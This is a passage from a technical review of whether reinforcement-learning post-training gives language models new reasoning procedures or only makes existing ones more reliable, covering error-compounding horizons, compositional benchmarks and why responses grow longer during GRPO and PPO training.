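The horizon H_s is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a given success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

When per-step accuracy p is 0.99, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. At p = 0.999, it is 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy makes the horizon ten times longer. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles it.

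*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests with short questions can make progress look slower than it is. Doubling the horizon from 64 steps to 128 only requires per-step accuracy to rise from about 98.9% to 99.5%, a change such tests would hardly detect.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Dropping the second assumption can change the result completely. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, but after a mistake it has a 10% chance at each later step of repairing it. If e is the chance of a mistake and r the chance of a repair, the chance that the model is on the right track settles at

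r / (r + e) = 0.10 / 0.11 ≈ 91%,

however long the problem is. Without repairs, the same model would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 steps. So post-training could greatly extend a model's range just by teaching it to check its work. Under the definition used here, that is construction only if the base model couldn't already check and repair its steps.

### A base model can look incapable when it isn't

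A base model can have a complete procedure for solving a long problem and still fail at it hundreds of times. Much of the case that post-training builds new procedures rests on failures like these, on problems that the trained models solve. If each of 50 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.8, one attempt succeeds with probability of about 0.000014, and pass@1024 is about 1.5%. If training raises the per-step probability to 0.99, a single attempt succeeds about 60% of the time.

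| Per-step accuracy | 50% horizon | Chance of completing 50 steps | pass@1024 at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 steps | 0.0014% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 60% | practically 100% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 95% | practically 100% |

The procedure is the same in every row. So if the base model fails all 1,024 tries at a long problem, that is weak evidence that it lacked the procedure, unless the researchers also know how reliably it performs each step.

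This objection doesn't support the strict selection view, because the model carries out the same procedure better instead of using it more often. Krishnamurthy and colleagues called this kind of change "strategy improvement."

Pass@k can still help distinguish these explanations. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, used SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions. In one version, the test commands require longer action sequences than the training commands. On this version, GRPO with partial credit for correct actions and structure raised the pass@1 of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 11.0% to 23.9%, but pass@10 barely changed, from 23.8% to 24.4%.

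If the fine-tuned model had been 11% likely to solve each command, its pass@10 would have been about 69%. Its successes must have been concentrated on roughly a quarter of the commands. After GRPO, the model solved about as many commands as before, but it solved them on almost every try. If GRPO had lowered the error rate generally, the model should have solved more commands within ten tries. This gain at greater length looks like selection, and Fu and Liu similarly conclude that GRPO mainly ranked correct outputs higher.

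### Gains that fewer mistakes can't explain

The objection fails if the base model's individual steps were already reliable. To check this, researchers can give the model a correct intermediate state, ask for only the next step, and compare p^n with its actual success on whole problems. Qu's experiment with five-digit strings came close to this test. The models were nearly perfect on each separate operation. At 99% accuracy per operation, for example, they should have solved about 96% of four-operation problems, but they solved none. Fewer errors on the separate operations therefore can't explain how Gemma later solved nearly half of the test problems.

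Improved reliability also can't explain kinds of solutions that the base model didn't produce. One example is the macro contractions in the invented rewrite grammar, which a model wouldn't produce however carefully it applied single rules.

If a model's per-step accuracy stays constant, doubling the number of steps squares its success rate. After training that included two-function problems, Yuan and colleagues' string model solved 70% of problems with two functions. Constant accuracy would predict 59% with three functions and 41% with five, but the model solved about 30% and 6%. Either the problems with more functions required more than repetition, or the model became less reliable as it went on.

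### Why accuracy can fall as a task goes on

Sinha and colleagues tested whether per-step accuracy stays constant. Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −30, the correct totals after each word in turn are 12 and −18.

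The researchers told Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to answer without reasoning first. All except the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would take 69 turns to fall to 50%. Reaching 50% in 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of only about 95.5%.

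The researchers measured accuracy directly and confirmed that it fell over the turns. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just earlier errors carrying over.

The context gets longer with every turn, which could reduce accuracy by itself. The model's earlier mistakes might also influence its later answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

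Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so the longer context did some harm. Adding errors lowered it further. Three much larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but also got worse as the share of errors rose. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another.

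Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon as Sinha and colleagues define it, because they count a run as a failure from its first mistake, so only accuracy after an error-free history matters. It matters more in tasks where a model could still recover, because it makes recovery less likely. It can also lead researchers to underestimate p, the model's accuracy on a step from a correct state, if they average accuracy over the model's own runs and include turns that follow a mistake.

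Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters kept going for longer, without any further training, when its context included only the most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. A shorter window removes both old mistakes and extra context, so the gain doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The method also works only because a running total doesn't depend on anything before the previous total.

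Reasoning before each answer seems to stop self-conditioning, the tendency of models to become less accurate when the history contains errors. With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. Alternatively, earlier turns may have had less influence because the prompt left out their reasoning. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers, which fits the second explanation. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps still self-conditioned. If reinforcement learning made the difference, it helped the models stay accurate for more turns without teaching them anything new about addition.

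In another test, the models received a whole list of words at once and had to give the final total. The researchers measured the longest list each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested this way couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, but they illustrate the formula. If no model corrected its mistakes, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Different error rates could explain the whole gap without any difference in procedure.

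The running total is much simpler than most long tasks. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. The estimate required a good deal of judgement, since it is often unclear which steps in such tasks were wrong.

### Problems with the same number of steps but a different structure

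In the number puzzle Countdown, an expression that combines four numbers always uses three operations but can arrange them in different ways. Park and colleagues could therefore compare arrangements without changing the number of operations. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles of three and four numbers, with each arrangement about equally common in the training set. The usual random generation of puzzles greatly favours simple sums, because it can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways and A/(B − C/D) in only one.

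The table covers four-number expressions in which division is the last operation carried out. Each figure shows what share of a model's answers with that structure were correct.

| Structure | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B)/(C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | (A − B/C)/D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

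If every operation had the same accuracy p, the predicted score would be p^3 in all three rows. The balanced expressions are easier partly because their two halves don't depend on each other, so the longest chain of dependent operations is two instead of three. Left-heavy and right-heavy expressions both have a chain of three, so chain length can't explain any difference between them.

Park and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions to the need to look ahead. A model writes from left to right, so for a right-heavy expression such as A/(B − C/D), it has to commit to dividing A before it has written the divisor. The evidence for this explanation is strongest in the smallest model. The 3-billion-parameter model scored almost the same on both kinds of expression.

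The models also improved on puzzles larger than those in training. With 32 tries, they solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number ones. These larger puzzles need only one or two more operations but have many more possible expressions to search. More reliable arithmetic and a more efficient search could explain the improvement without a new procedure.

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues removed from training all puzzles built on A/B + C, along with the four-number puzzles that extend it. The model still learned to use these structures, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could write expressions of this kind but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many samples as in training.

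More accurate arithmetic alone can't explain this, because the base model mainly struggled to recognise when to use the structure. But in Countdown the expression is the answer, and the procedure is the search that finds it. A model that became better at searching would find answers of many shapes, including shapes missing from its training. The result is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorised shapes, but it doesn't show whether the search was new. Park and colleagues say their findings are compatible with reinforcement learning either strengthening existing solutions or discovering new ones.

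### Harder versions, combined skills and new methods

*OMEGA* tests mathematical generalization with problems generated from templates, each with several levels of difficulty. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on problems at levels 1 and 2 and tested it at level 3. On one type of logic puzzle, the model started at 30% accuracy, and training added 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 at level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

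The gains shrank at higher levels. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, with longer answers at higher levels. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even when training included levels 1 to 4.

Improved reliability would produce this kind of plateau. If training raises per-step accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9, success on a 5-step problem rises from 33% to 59%, while success on a 30-step problem rises only from about 0.1% to 4%. A gain that fades with difficulty therefore neither indicates a new procedure nor rules one out.

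Models can fail at harder levels for reasons other than accumulated slips. *OMEGA* examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to questions about the rank of a matrix, which a standard sequence of calculations can find. From level 1 to level 7, explicit calculation fell from about 65% of the reasoning to below 40%, while the share spent guessing at the answer rose. The calculations the model did carry out became more accurate. It seems to have failed partly because it stopped working through the procedure, so training could extend its range just by getting it to continue. This evidence covers only one type of problem, and another language model labeled the reasoning steps.

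Combining skills was harder than extending one. Models often reached about 70% accuracy on each skill, but their accuracy on problems that combined two skills usually rose by only a few points. If those problems only required using one skill and then the other, a model with 70% accuracy on each should solve about 49% of them.

However, 49% isn't quite a fair expectation, because the researchers avoided problems that a model could solve by using the skills one after the other. In one case, they trained the model on common divisors of integers and the roots of polynomials, then tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. A model could be very reliable at both trained skills and still lack a method for this.

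The hardest tests looked like the training problems but required a different method, so applying the old one more carefully wouldn't help much. In one, the model trained on polynomials whose roots it could find by testing a list of candidates, then faced a polynomial that needed a clever substitution. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. On matrix rank, training lowered accuracy by 30 points, from about 70%. On these tests, reinforcement learning showed little sign of finding new methods.

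### What happens when each problem depends on the last

The chained problems in *Composition-RL* are closer to simple repetition. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The chained version calls this sum X, defines Y as X − 6, and replaces the number 1 in a second problem with Y. The reward depends only on the answer to the second problem.

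Training on chains of two improved results on chains of three, and greater reliability on each problem might explain this. To check, we can treat a chain of three as three equally hard problems. The accuracy per problem needed to produce each result is then the cube root of that result.

| Model size | Ordinary training: chains of three | Accuracy per problem needed | Training on chains of two: chains of three | Accuracy per problem needed |
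|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 74% | 69.4% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 77% | 73.7% | 90% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 89% | 80.4% | 93% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 84% | 78.4% | 92% |

If the smallest model's reliability rose from 74% to 89% per problem, that would be enough to explain the step from two problems to three.

These percentages reflect both solving each problem and passing its result to the next, and much of the improvement may have come from the second part. During ordinary training, the smallest model eventually answered about 75% of its training problems correctly in all eight tries. Its average accuracy on single training problems was therefore above 75%, while its results on chains correspond to 74% per problem. This suggests that the model lost some accuracy when it had to use one answer in the next problem, although the test problems may also have been harder.

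Other experiments in *Composition-RL* support the same conclusion. Ordinary training gave an average of 28.1% across six benchmarks, and training on the same number of chained problems gave 30.3%. Putting the two problems side by side without linking them lowered the average to 24.8%. With chained problems that told the model the intermediate value, the average was 28.0%. The benefit seems to have come from having to work out and use the first answer, since longer prompts alone didn't help.

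An outcome reward on a chain also provides some feedback on the first problem. Only 0.43% of the responses the team analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value, and the model got better at finding the intermediate value during training. Chaining also makes easy problems useful again, because the model may sometimes fail a chain of two problems that it always solves separately, and training can correct those failures. Both effects could make an existing procedure more reliable.

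### Training on the parts or on the whole

In September 2026, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* directly compared practice on single operations with practice on sequences of them. The tasks involve common data structures, which are ways of storing information in a program. A single-operation task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

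The team trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on either single operations or composed tasks, for the same number of training steps. Length meant the size of the starting data for single operations and the number of operations for composed tasks. Training lengths ranged from 5 to 10, and tests went up to 30.

| Composed task | Trained on single operations | Trained on composed tasks |
|---|---|---|
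| Repeated insertion | small improvement | clear improvement |
| Insertions and deletions in random order | little or no improvement | clear improvement |
| Building a tree from separate branches | little improvement, soon near zero as length grows | much better, but also falls sharply |

Training on composed tasks also preserved or improved accuracy on single operations, as expected, since a composed task includes practice on its parts. The comparison was therefore not quite equal. A problem with ten operations gives a model more practice than a problem with one, which could explain some of the advantage on repeated insertion.

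Extra practice on single operations poorly explains the results on trees, because all the models were already close to perfect on those operations. Building the tree requires the model to complete separate branches and then combine their results, and only training on whole trees helped much with that.

The paper explains the difference with a bound on the failure rate. If ε is the model's error rate on single-operation tasks, and a composed task has T steps, then

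chance of failure ≤ C_T × ε.

C_T measures how poorly the single-operation tasks cover the situations that come up in a composed task. To calculate it, we divide the number of times each situation is expected to come up in T steps by its share of the single-operation data, then take the largest result. If the single-operation data contain situations in the same proportions as the composed task, C_T equals T. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the bound is then 30%, close to the 26% failure rate that p^n implies.

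Single-operation accuracy can be almost useless for predicting success on long tasks if the same situations occur at different rates in the two. Suppose a model always fails in one situation, which makes up 0.1% of single-operation tasks but 10% of the steps in long tasks. Its single-operation accuracy is 99.9%, so the p^n estimate of its chance of completing 30 steps is 0.999^30, or about 97%. The real chance is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Switching from inserting to deleting could be such a situation, since it never occurs in a task with only one operation.

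A model that performs separate operations almost perfectly but fails at longer tasks may be making ordinary mistakes in states that the short tasks never tested, so its failure doesn't prove that it needs a new procedure. To rule out ordinary mistakes, researchers would have to measure its accuracy on states taken from the middle of long solutions, with every earlier step correct.

The tree results may go beyond this. When several branches are ready at once, the model has to decide what to do next and later retrieve results from different places, and no single-operation task requires either. The paper's bound gives no guarantee for such cases. Still, accuracy before composed training fell towards zero as the trees grew, which implies that the model could already build some of the smaller ones. Composed training may have made that ability more reliable rather than created it.

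## Why responses grow longer during reinforcement learning, and whether the extra length keeps helping

The best-known case of responses growing longer during reinforcement learning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO, without any supervised fine-tuning. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, while the average response got steadily longer, with reasoning that ran from hundreds to thousands of tokens.

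DeepSeek raised the limit on response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200 of the run, though it describes this growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". Length and accuracy both jumped then, so the old limit had probably been restricting both. A response that hits the limit before giving an answer gets no reward, even if its reasoning is sound. The limit doesn't always determine the length, though. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, describes one run that settled at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000 and another that settled at about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000.

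Reinforcement learning might lengthen responses by favouring long answers that the model could already write. The growth could also be a side effect of how the algorithm weights tokens. Or the model might be learning to use the extra tokens to search for an answer and check it. Of the three explanations, this last one is the most compatible with post-training building a new procedure.

### Long answers that were already there

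In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) reproduced the growth in response length in a small transformer pretrained on data they had generated. The task was to compute the parity of 50 random bits, each written as 1 or −1 so that the parity is their product. A short answer gives only this product, while a long answer gives the running product after every bit, ending with the parity. For the bits 1, −1, −1, the short answer is 1 and the long answer is 1, −1, 1.

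In the main experiment, 25% of the pretraining examples had long answers. After about 10 million examples, the model still answered with a single token and did no better than chance. The team then switched to GRPO with a reward for the correct final token. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and response length rose from 1 token to 50, the length of the long answers in pretraining.

The pretrained model could already reason step by step, although its chance-level score makes it look as if the model discovered this later. That score came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. With random sampling, the model wrote a long, correct answer about 25% of the time and a short guess otherwise. Guesses are right half the time, so its sampled accuracy was about 62.5% (25% plus half of 75%). Pass@k wouldn't have revealed the long procedure, because repeated guesses would also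 score well, but reading a few sampled answers would have.

The growth in length follows from this mixture. Let p be the share of long answers, and assume that long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time. If training keeps only the correct answers and the model learns to reproduce that selection, the new share is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

The odds of a long answer, p/(1 − p), double in each round, so a share of 0.25 becomes 0.40, then 0.57, then 0.73. The average length rises because the model writes long answers more often, not because any answer gets longer.

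The same assumptions explain why greedy accuracy jumps so suddenly. The first token of a long answer is the first bit itself. A short guess matches that bit half the time, so the first bit is the most likely first token, with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. Once the model has written it, the chance that the answer continues is

p / ((1 + p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p),

and the chance that it stops is (1 − p)/(1 + p). Greedy decoding continues only if 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above 1/3. At p = 0.25, stopping has a probability of 60%, so the model writes the first bit and stops. After one round p is 0.40, continuing has a probability of 57%, and every greedy answer is long and correct.

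Both results agree with the theorems of Tsilivis and colleagues. Their first theorem shows that greedy decoding has chance accuracy when p is below 1/3 and perfect accuracy when p is above it. Their second gives the same update, 2p/(1 + p), up to a small error, and shows that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. By the doubling rule, a model that starts with 1% long answers needs six rounds to pass the threshold, and one that starts with one in a million needs 19.

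The theorems apply to a simplified linear model trained in rounds on its own answers, with a reward that requires every written step to be right. The evidence for transformers and GRPO is experimental. The transformers showed a threshold near 1/3, and their accuracy improved under several reinforcement learning algorithms.

This is almost pure selection, since training mostly changed how often the model used each way of answering. It also depended on the model having learned the long procedure in pretraining. When reinforcement learning started too early, responses sometimes grew longer without the model learning to solve the task.

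Tsilivis and colleagues found similar results for multiplication. They pretrained transformers on products of two numbers, with written working in only some of the examples. When 10% or 25% of the 5-digit examples included working, greedy accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% after reinforcement learning. With 7-digit numbers and working in 10% of examples, the model never learned the written method in pretraining, and reinforcement learning didn't help.

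The result was less clear for a pretrained language model. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model on GSM8K solutions, only 5% of which included the reasoning, and then applied GRPO. The model quickly reached the accuracy of one fine-tuned on full reasoning, and its responses came to resemble the fine-tuning solutions. Accuracy and length then kept rising, and the responses no longer looked like those solutions. The team suggests that the model was now drawing on its original pretraining. That is plausible, but this later growth might also include something new.

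### Growth as a side effect of the algorithm

GRPO, in the form most researchers use, averages the training signal over the tokens of each response. If response i has score A_i and L_i tokens, each token gets a weight of

A_i / L_i.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this division lengthens wrong answers. In the earlier example, two of eight answers are right and each wrong answer scores −0.58. Each token then gets a weight of −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, training instead favors short ones, whose tokens each get more encouragement.

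Training thus pushes a model that is often wrong toward longer responses, whether or not the extra length helps it solve problems. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) predicts that hard training sets will increase length until the model gets most answers right. Consistent with this bias, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. Hard problems could also explain the difference, since they take more text to solve and the model fails on them more often.

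Liu and colleagues tested the explanation with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both methods. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO eliminated this continued growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. But length still increased along with the reward, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

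It is hard to tell how much the bias contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's response length. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* scores each response as a whole and doesn't show the division by length, but the code may differ. Liu and colleagues found such a mismatch in PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The standard PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations they checked did.

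### Longer answers to unsolvable problems

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved. DeepSeek had made this model by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on R1's responses. Every answer earned the same reward of −0.5, but under PPO the training loss still fell as responses grew longer.

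PPO assigns the final reward to the last token and passes it back to earlier tokens, usually multiplying it by 0.95 at each step. Ignoring errors in PPO's own predictions of the reward, the total over a long response is about

r (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 20r,

whatever the length. The usual code then divides by the number of tokens, T, so the average signal is 20r/T. With r = −0.5, it is −0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000. The model can reduce its penalty just by writing more.

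GRPO, by contrast, gets no signal from correctness on unsolvable problems. For groups with both right and wrong answers, Fatemi and colleagues dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation because a longer response also has more tokens to add up, which offsets the division by length. They argue instead that training on a wrong answer makes all its tokens less likely, including the marker that ends the response, so the model becomes more likely to continue.

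The two explanations are compatible, because the weight on each token, including the end marker, shrinks as a response gets longer, even if the sum over the response does not. The end-marker argument is also incomplete, because right answers end with the same marker. The scores in a GRPO group add up to zero, so without the division by length, the updates that encourage and discourage stopping roughly cancel out when every response is finished. Training instead makes the model more likely to stop after text that resembles a right answer and less likely to stop after text that resembles a wrong one. If the model can partly tell that its current answer is wrong, responses could then get longer for a good reason.

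The choice of algorithm can also discourage long responses. DeepSeek notes that PPO commonly applies a penalty at every token for drifting from an earlier version of the model. This penalty can add up over a longer response, which may keep responses short. The growth in response length during training therefore partly reflects implementation details that have little to do with reasoning.

### Growth on problems that need no more thought

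Responses also get longer on problems that a model already solves every time. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed such problems during GRPO training. These problems give GRPO no training signal, but the model's answers to them grew longer on both training and test problems. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model had the same effect.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to spillover from harder problems. During reinforcement learning, words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems, with a larger increase on the hard ones. These words often introduce another stretch of reasoning. If they help on hard problems, training makes them more likely in general, and the model starts to reconsider answers that were already right.

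This explanation rests on a correlation between the words and response length, which doesn't show that the words caused the growth. A model that had learned exactly when to check its work probably wouldn't write more on problems it always solves. It seems more likely that training strengthened a broad tendency, which may or may not have existed beforehand.

### Using the extra length to search and check

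Longer responses can help when a model can recognise a wrong answer and try again. If the attempts are independent and the model always correctly identifies whether an attempt succeeded, the success rate of a response with k attempts follows the pass@k formula. At a 10% success rate per attempt, a response with ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time and one with twenty succeeds 88% of the time. The increase comes from making more attempts after failures, with no improvement in the success rate of each attempt.

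Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a simplified model of long reasoning in *e3* to argue that reinforcement learning makes responses usefully longer when a language model is better at checking answers than at finding them. They tested this on two tasks with small Llama models. In the number puzzle Countdown, checking an expression is much easier than finding one. In multiplication of two 5-digit numbers, checking the whole product is about as hard as calculating it.

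The team varied the training budget, the maximum number of tokens allowed in a response during training. In Countdown, accuracy and response length both rose as the budget increased from 512 to 2,048 tokens. In multiplication, accuracy stopped improving at a budget of about 2,048 tokens, and responses stayed well below the limit. The team then fine-tuned the multiplication model on solutions that included checks of intermediate steps. After this, reinforcement learning produced longer responses, as in Countdown.

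Training against wrong answers also seems to contribute to longer responses. Without the part of the training signal that makes wrong answers less likely, the number of attempts per Countdown response and the response length both levelled off, and accuracy was worse. With the full signal, the model became more likely to try again after a failed attempt instead of stopping. This fits the idea that training mainly changes when the model stops.

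During training on Countdown, each new attempt came to depend more on the earlier ones, and the model learned not to repeat the attempt it had just made. It may have learned a better search procedure, or become more consistent in using one that the starting model already used.

Some evidence suggests that base models can already check their work before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that was later trained into R1-Zero, and some of its responses contained phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" and attempts to verify the problem. R1-Zero's responses included this kind of reflection more often, but the ones that did weren't necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of reasoning, and that this let the base model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

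The base model might write "wait" in imitation of text it has seen and then fail to find the error, so a few reflective phrases don't prove that it had a working search procedure. To settle this, researchers would have to compare how often the base model and the trained model find and correct real mistakes.

### When length and accuracy come apart

Rewarding length directly usually doesn't improve accuracy. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers rewarded a small vision-language model for longer responses. The responses became much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), several ways of encouraging length all made responses longer, but fewer responses finished, and the researchers warn that such training can reduce accuracy.

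A model can also improve without writing more. *Rank-R1* (2025) trained models to rank documents by relevance, and their reward rose throughout training with no noticeable growth in response length. The paper suggests that the task didn't need long reasoning and that the instruction-tuned starting models already reasoned well enough.

Wu and colleagues found even clearer cases. Their method selects groups in which every answer is right, cuts off any response that is unusually long for its group, and scores it again. A response that loses its final answer to the cut counts as wrong, which discourages the extra length. The table compares models before and after training, using the version with an 8,000-token training budget. All the starting models were distilled, meaning they had learned from R1's responses.

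| Parameters | AIME 2024 accuracy before | Average tokens before | Accuracy after | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0% | 15,498 | 52.2% | 5,151 |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 13,088 | 62.6% | 4,903 |
| 32 billion | 72.4% | 10,299 | 73.2% | 4,151 |

The smallest model gained 22 points while its responses shrank to a third of their original length, so a distilled model's responses can contain a lot of text that doesn't improve accuracy. The length budget in training was below the starting models' average response length on these problems, which would itself have favoured shorter responses. The results don't show that R1-Zero could have reached 77.9% with short responses, because these models had already learned from R1's long responses.

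Comparisons of right and wrong answers are harder to interpret. Fatemi and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers on MATH500 and 11,519 for wrong ones, which they describe as a strong correlation between brevity and accuracy. But the averages combine easy and difficult problems, and models tend to write more and fail more often on difficult ones. Testing whether the extra text does any harm would require comparing long and short answers to the same problem.

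Even when length and accuracy rise together, part of the gain may come from the model getting used to the prompt format. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks when it received only the question, and 7.9% with the prompt format that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. After reinforcement learning with suitable questions, it reached about 40% with either prompt. About 25 of the roughly 32 points gained with the R1-Zero format therefore only restored what the model could already do without it.

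### Reasoning past the training budget

A model that has learned to search should keep benefiting when it gets more tokens than its training allowed. Setlur and colleagues tested ten open reasoning models on AIME 2025 with up to about 32,000 tokens, which they estimate was 1.5 to 2 times the training budget. They cut the full responses off at various lengths and counted an answer only if it appeared before the cut. Accuracy mostly levelled off at 16,000 tokens, with small gains after that.

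The models that had gone through reinforcement learning showed no strong advantage in extrapolating to longer responses over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had gone through only supervised fine-tuning on R1's responses. So reinforcement learning doesn't by itself produce better extrapolation in response length. Setlur and colleagues suspect that R1's responses varied enough in length to teach the distilled model to continue when necessary.

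The curve in this test may be flat because the model keeps reasoning without improving its accuracy, or because it has already finished its response. A response that ends at 9,000 tokens gains nothing from a limit of 32,000. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to report the share of responses that were unfinished at each token limit.

To improve extrapolation, Setlur and colleagues developed a training recipe, also called e3. It starts from a model that can check its own answers, retains the training signal that wrong answers provide, and increases problem difficulty and the token budget together. They applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, first on easy mathematics problems with a budget of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard problems with 16,000.

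Their experiments with other budgets show why the combination matters. A model trained on easy problems with only 4,000 tokens did best when tested at 4,000, but did not improve when the test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000, because training with the short limit had penalised responses that needed more attempts. Training at 16,000 tokens from the start was harder to optimise, and the resulting model did worse at 16,000 than one trained at 8,000. With a training budget of 8,000, using only easy problems gave better AIME 2025 results at 32,000 tokens than using training sets that included harder problems.

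To choose the token budget for the next stage, the team tests the current model on that stage's problems. They pick the smallest budget at which doubling the tokens would multiply accuracy by no more than a set factor, such as 1.2. For example, if accuracy is 40% at 8,000 tokens and 46% at 16,000, the ratio is 1.15 and 8,000 is enough. This budget leaves room for most of the model's current reasoning and makes training easier than a larger one would.

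The final model kept improving on AIME 2025 as its token budget rose to 32,000, twice the largest budget used in training. The table compares its pass@k with that of Qwen3-1.7B.

| Tries (k) | Qwen3-1.7B | After e3 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 43.8% | 8.3 |
| 2 | 41.4% | 51.1% | 9.7 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 56.7% | 9.7 |
| 8 | 52.4% | 60.8% | 8.4 |
| 16 | 58.3% | 64.0% | 5.7 |
| 32 | 65.2% | 67.2% | 2.0 |

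On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition for students, pass@1 rose from 22.2% to 24.7% and pass@32 from 54.9% to 56.1%. Setlur and colleagues take the higher pass@32 as evidence that training did more than concentrate the model on solutions it already found. This evidence is weak because a difference of 2 points on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, is less than one problem. The gap also shrank as k increased, roughly as it would if training had only concentrated the model on those solutions.

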